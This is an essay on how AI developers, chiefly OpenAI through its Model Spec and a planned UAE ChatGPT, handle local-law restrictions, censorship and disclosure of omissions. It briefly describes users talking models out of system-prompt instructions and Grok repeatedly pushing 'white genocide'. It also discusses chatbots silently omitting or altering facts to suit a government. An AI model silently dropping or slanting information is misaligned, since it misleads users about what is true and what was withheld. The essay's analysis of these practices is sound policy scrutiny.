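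A developer that cared about accuracy and consent would have prevented most of this output without any order. A case tests deference to local law only when the law forbids an answer that the developer considers true and harmless. X's partial block also shows a weakness in using local law as the only limit, because women in countries that had not yet banned such images got less protection although the injury was the same.

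### OpenAI's rules on local law

OpenAI has published more about local law than most of its competitors, mainly in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI (2025) sets "red-line principles" for every use of the models. It promises never to let anyone use them for severe harms such as genocide, persecution or mass surveillance, or for large-scale manipulation, exclusion or "eroding participation in civic processes". It also commits to protecting privacy. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company rebuilt the document around five values in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the red lines unchanged.

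OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) included a rule to comply with applicable laws. By early 2025 the rule was in the highest tier, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company split that tier in two in September 2025. The October 2025 version places the rule in the lower part, called "system". A business that builds an app on OpenAI's models can't switch the rule off, but OpenAI can vary it by country. OpenAI can't vary the "root" rules in the upper part, so the ban on sexual content involving minors applies regardless of local law.

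The rule also bears on whose law applies. OpenAI mentions two connecting factors, the user's location and that of the "developer", meaning the business that built the app. For the Dutch couple on holiday in Dubai, the user's location is the Emirates and the developer's is Singapore. Neither factor points to the Netherlands, where the couple will marry, though OpenAI gives these factors only as examples.

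If local law requires a change to a reply, the model must tell the user in that reply what type of information it has left out and why, without revealing the information. It must also identify anything it has added. OpenAI adds that the model must "avoid undermining users' ability to form informed opinions", which is hard to do when the reply leaves out information.

OpenAI says it follows local law so that everyone can have access to AI, and the Spec's goals include keeping OpenAI's "license to operate." These are reasons to comply with a law rather than defer to it. They don't depend on who made the law, so OpenAI treats an Emirati decree and a Dutch statute alike unless one of them crosses a red line. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 version puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws" when explaining the purpose of root rules, and he considers this a change for the worse.

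### The exception for legal compliance

OpenAI makes further promises about its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. One is that adapting ChatGPT to a country will never override any rule above the Spec's weakest level. The October 2025 text includes an exception in brackets, "except as it relates to legal compliance", which presumably still stands because the red lines have not changed.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026), a statement on adapting its products to different countries, allows localisation to affect language and tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". A few lines later, though, OpenAI accepts that it may have to omit content for legal reasons.

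The two texts are consistent if an openly marked gap doesn't change the balance of facts, which is true when the gap is small. But suppose a reply about June 1989 gives the Chinese government's account, then says that it omits information about casualties because of Chinese law. Every sentence is accurate and the user knows that something is missing, but the reply is still one-sided. OpenAI would do better to promise that if the law requires the model to leave out one side of a dispute, the model won't present the other side as a full answer.

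OpenAI's red lines might settle the most extreme cases, but their wording permits both a broad and a narrow reading. Keeping a whole population ignorant of what its government did could reasonably count as large-scale manipulation, or as eroding participation in civic processes. On that broad reading, OpenAI could not offer a ChatGPT that obeyed China's rules on political speech. A narrow reading would mainly prevent uses like tracking dissidents.

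### A ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates

OpenAI's February statement describes a pilot of a ChatGPT for Estonian students that follows their curriculum. The same day the statement was published, Albergotti (2026) reported on a much more sensitive project in a Semafor article, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. OpenAI was working with G42, an Emirati AI company, on a version for the government of the United Arab Emirates. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on it said the Emirates hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. G42's chairman is the Emirati president's brother and the country's national security adviser.

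The public in the Emirates would keep the global ChatGPT, with restrictions where Emirati law prohibits something and a message telling users so.

A government chatbot that took the monarchy's side might not break OpenAI's published rules. OpenAI's ban on changing the balance of facts covers products it offers directly to consumers, and its Model Spec only encourages business customers to follow the ban. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* classes objectivity as a default that an explicit instruction can override. G42 could presumably give that instruction, as long as the result didn't amount to large-scale manipulation.

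This is tolerable for a tool that drafts memos inside a ministry. It would be much worse if schools or public information services used the same version, because residents would then hear the monarchy's views from something that looked like ChatGPT. OpenAI could prevent this by contractually limiting the version to government staff and requiring a visible label on anything it writes for the public.

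The wording of the message planned for ordinary users also matters. In Albergotti's hypothetical example, someone who asks ChatGPT about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content might see a message that the request violates local law. That would often be false, because a ban on promotion doesn't make it a crime to ask a question, and a frightened user might believe they had just committed one. The message should instead describe the company's position, for example that a particular law prevents it from providing some of the information. It is hard to see why any message should appear for the two men in Dubai, who only want a venue in Amsterdam.

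OpenAI has a financial interest in how it interprets Emirati law. MGX, an investment firm that G42 backs, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, and Albergotti notes that Abu Dhabi may be crucial to the company's next fundraising round. This is a good reason to want the government's demands in writing, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI will give way.

### What other developers have published

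Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic lists the rule of law and legitimate authority among the many values Claude should weigh, along with political freedom and access to information. It also asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people gained power through a process widely seen as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly.

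Those questions resemble the ones a developer would ask about how a law was made, although Anthropic applies them to grabs for power and not to everyday statutes. In the constitution, Anthropic also points out that laws may not anticipate what AI can do, or may change for the worse, and it doesn't want Claude's support for checks and balances to depend on the law requiring them. It describes conscience and professional decency as a backstop for cases where the law would permit something terrible.

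This gives Claude better grounds than OpenAI's rule for refusing to serve a government that has legalised persecution, but it also makes Claude less predictable. Under OpenAI's rule, a user in Dubai knows roughly what to expect, whereas two copies of Claude could weigh the same values differently. Anthropic doesn't set out whose law Claude should follow when countries disagree. It does require that users can always find out what Claude won't help with in a particular product, so that they can look elsewhere. Claude doesn't have to give the reason, whereas OpenAI's rule on legal omissions requires it.

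Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral mostly tell their users to obey the law, and are less specific about what they will do when a government tells them to change an answer. Google publishes guidelines for its Gemini app and reports how many requests it receives from governments to remove content from its services. Meta has committed to the UN Guiding Principles and reports the content it restricts on its social networks under local law. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. Mistral, a French company, offers many open-weight models and leaves much of the responsibility for content to the businesses that use them.

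Meta's licence for Llama 4, an open-weight model family that can process images, also restricts use by location, giving no rights to people or companies based in the European Union. Nothing in the downloaded files enforces this restriction, so a student in Rotterdam could run the model without permission.

European regulators will learn more than users do about how companies restrict their models. Chan (2026) explains in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that companies that sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI must report to the EU's AI Office the principles their models should follow, the topics they should refuse and the system prompt. A company that quietly added a list of forbidden subjects for one government would have to disclose it or mislead the regulator, at least if it used the same model in Europe.

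### Where a company can build in a restriction

An engineer who must apply one country's law to a chatbot can do so at several points, from the model's training to the user's question.

An online service first estimates a user's location from their internet address, phone network, billing details or app store, and then decides which rules to apply. On its own, this location check can only switch something on or off, as when X disabled one kind of image in some countries.

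The system prompt can carry more detailed instructions. A company could add a paragraph for users in the Emirates that describes the relevant law and tells the model to say when it has left something out. The model processes this paragraph along with the question, so it can distinguish a wedding in Amsterdam from one in Dubai. But it may misinterpret the instruction, and a persistent user can sometimes persuade it to ignore the instruction. Users usually can't see the prompt. OpenAI notes that even businesses that build on its models may not know what its system messages contain.

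A filter is a separate program that checks the question or the finished answer. People who used DeepSeek's app in early 2025 sometimes saw it write several sentences about a forbidden subject, then replace them with an apology. The model could answer, but the filter removed what it wrote. Like Moonshot's filter on Kimi K3, DeepSeek's filter doesn't come with the downloaded model.

Further training changes the model itself. Albergotti reports that OpenAI adjusts a finished model for a new country because retraining one from scratch would cost too much. It can serve the adjusted version in that country only. This works well for dialects but is riskier for political subjects, because training can have side effects. OpenAI admits that a model may produce the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons and then behave unexpectedly in new situations. For example, a model trained to avoid criticizing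 one royal family might become evasive about monarchies in general.

Finally, the company can train the restriction into the model that it serves everywhere.

| Where the restriction is | Precision | Visibility to the user | Reversibility | Spread to other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Good on place, crude on content | High if a feature disappears | Minutes | Small: travellers and misrouted traffic |
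| System prompt | Good if the instruction is specific | Low unless the company publishes it or the model mentions it | Minutes | None if only local users get it |
| Output filter | Poor with keywords, better with a model that reads the whole answer | Often high, because text stops or vanishes | Minutes to days | None if local; downloaded copies escape it |
| Separately trained country version | Uncertain | Low | Easy to withdraw, slow to correct | Some, if other countries adopt it or others train on its answers |
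| The model served everywhere | Uncertain | Very low | Needs new training, and downloaded copies stay as they were | Complete |

The first three options suit legal restrictions best, because laws change and apply to particular places. A company could have deleted a line from a system prompt the day Arizona's repeal of its 1864 abortion ban took effect. But the same tools make censorship easy. If adding a country's demands takes ten minutes, a company can no longer tell a government that compliance is technically impossible, and officials who know this will ask for more.

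Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, because models are unpredictable, users can trick them, and small open-weight models can run on a phone. That is probably right about determined users, but most people use whatever assistant came with their phone or browser.

### Refusing, omitting, altering and leaving

The user's experience depends more on how openly the company acts than on the engineering. Online services have good precedents for openness. In 2012 Twitter began marking posts that it withheld in a single country, and it first used the system that October to hide a banned neo-Nazi group's account from users in Germany. In 2015 engineers adopted error code 451, which websites can return when a page is unavailable for legal reasons. Sites can also use it to name the authority behind the block.

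The public learns from an open refusal what its government has forbidden. Voters need that information in countries with elections, but governments may dislike having it disclosed. Readers learn a good deal even from a notice that information about "killings by the army in June 1989" was removed under Chinese law, so officials will press for something vaguer, such as "sensitive historical content". OpenAI's rule that a notice must give the type of information allows both wordings. Companies should use the most specific wording they lawfully can, and publish it so that people outside the country can check it.

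Silent omission is harder to justify. Someone who asks for the main criticisms of a religious text and receives four mild ones can't tell that the chatbot dropped six others. This can happen even when the model writes a full answer, if a filter then cuts part of it. OpenAI says the Spec covers the model and not the monitoring and enforcement around it. The model can't report a cut made after it has finished writing, so the filter has to produce its own notice.

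Altering the substance is the worst of these responses, and it can look minor. Google Maps shows people in India a solid border around the whole of Kashmir, as Indian law requires, and shows most other people dotted lines to mark a dispute. Neither group sees a label explaining that the map depends on their location. India's parliament is elected, so its law has a better claim to respect than a decree would, but the map still gives a user in Delhi a false belief about who controls what. A chatbot could state India's position, attribute it to India, and add that Pakistan and China control parts of the territory. If the law forbids that, it could openly refuse to answer.

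An answer should differ by country only if the facts themselves do, as with tax rates or the penalties for blasphemy.

A company that leaves a market avoids taking part in its censorship, and the threat to leave gives it some bargaining power. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later after adding privacy notices and an age check. A company can't reach this kind of compromise with a government that wants silence about a massacre. It was possible in Italy partly because the regulator had published specific complaints that OpenAI could fix.

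OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so the user in Shanghai who reaches one through a virtual private network is probably breaking the company's terms as well as Chinese rules. The companies cite security and legal risks more than objections to censorship. Their absence leaves her with domestic services that can't tell her what happened. Staying out is better than giving her a false account, but developers shouldn't consider it a service to her.

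### Whether models apply the right law

All these policies assume that a model knows the local law. The best-known tests are of legal research and are now old. In 2024 Matthew Dahl and colleagues asked general chatbots about real American court cases, and 58% to 88% of the answers contained invented or misstated information. The models did worse on trial courts than on the Supreme Court. Varun Magesh and colleagues then tested commercial research tools that look up sources before answering. The tools from the two largest legal publishers still gave false or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time. One recurring cause was reliance on a rule that didn't apply, for instance because it came from another jurisdiction or a later court had overturned it.

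Models have improved much since then, and many now search the web for current law. But those studies used questions that named the place, which chatbot users rarely do. The woman in Texas may ask whether she can get abortion pills by post without saying where she lives. The model then has to recognize that the answer depends on her location, infer it from her account or ask her, and find the current law there.

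A model can also identify the correct law but apply it too broadly. It might tell the couple in Dubai that it can't discuss their wedding because the Emirates doesn't recognise same-sex marriage. A test of legal knowledge wouldn't detect this error, because the model would have stated the law accurately and only misapplied it.

A useful test would therefore change one fact at a time. Researchers could keep the question the same and move the account from Amsterdam to Dubai, then change the wedding's location, and then have a user in Rotterdam connect through a Dubai server. For each version, they would record which country's law the model used, whether it applied that law to the wedding or only to conduct in Dubai, and whether the answer disclosed any omissions. They would need to test the finished product, because the model alone has no location check or filter.

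OpenAI has released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's rules as possible with a small number of examples, too few to show how a rule about local law works across more than a hundred countries. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission in the newest version of the Spec that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The article also highlights a new principle that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. OpenAI wrote this about memories and past conversations, but it suits location just as well and would help with local law. A user in Dubai should be able to ask whether someone in Amsterdam would have got a different reply, and get a truthful answer.
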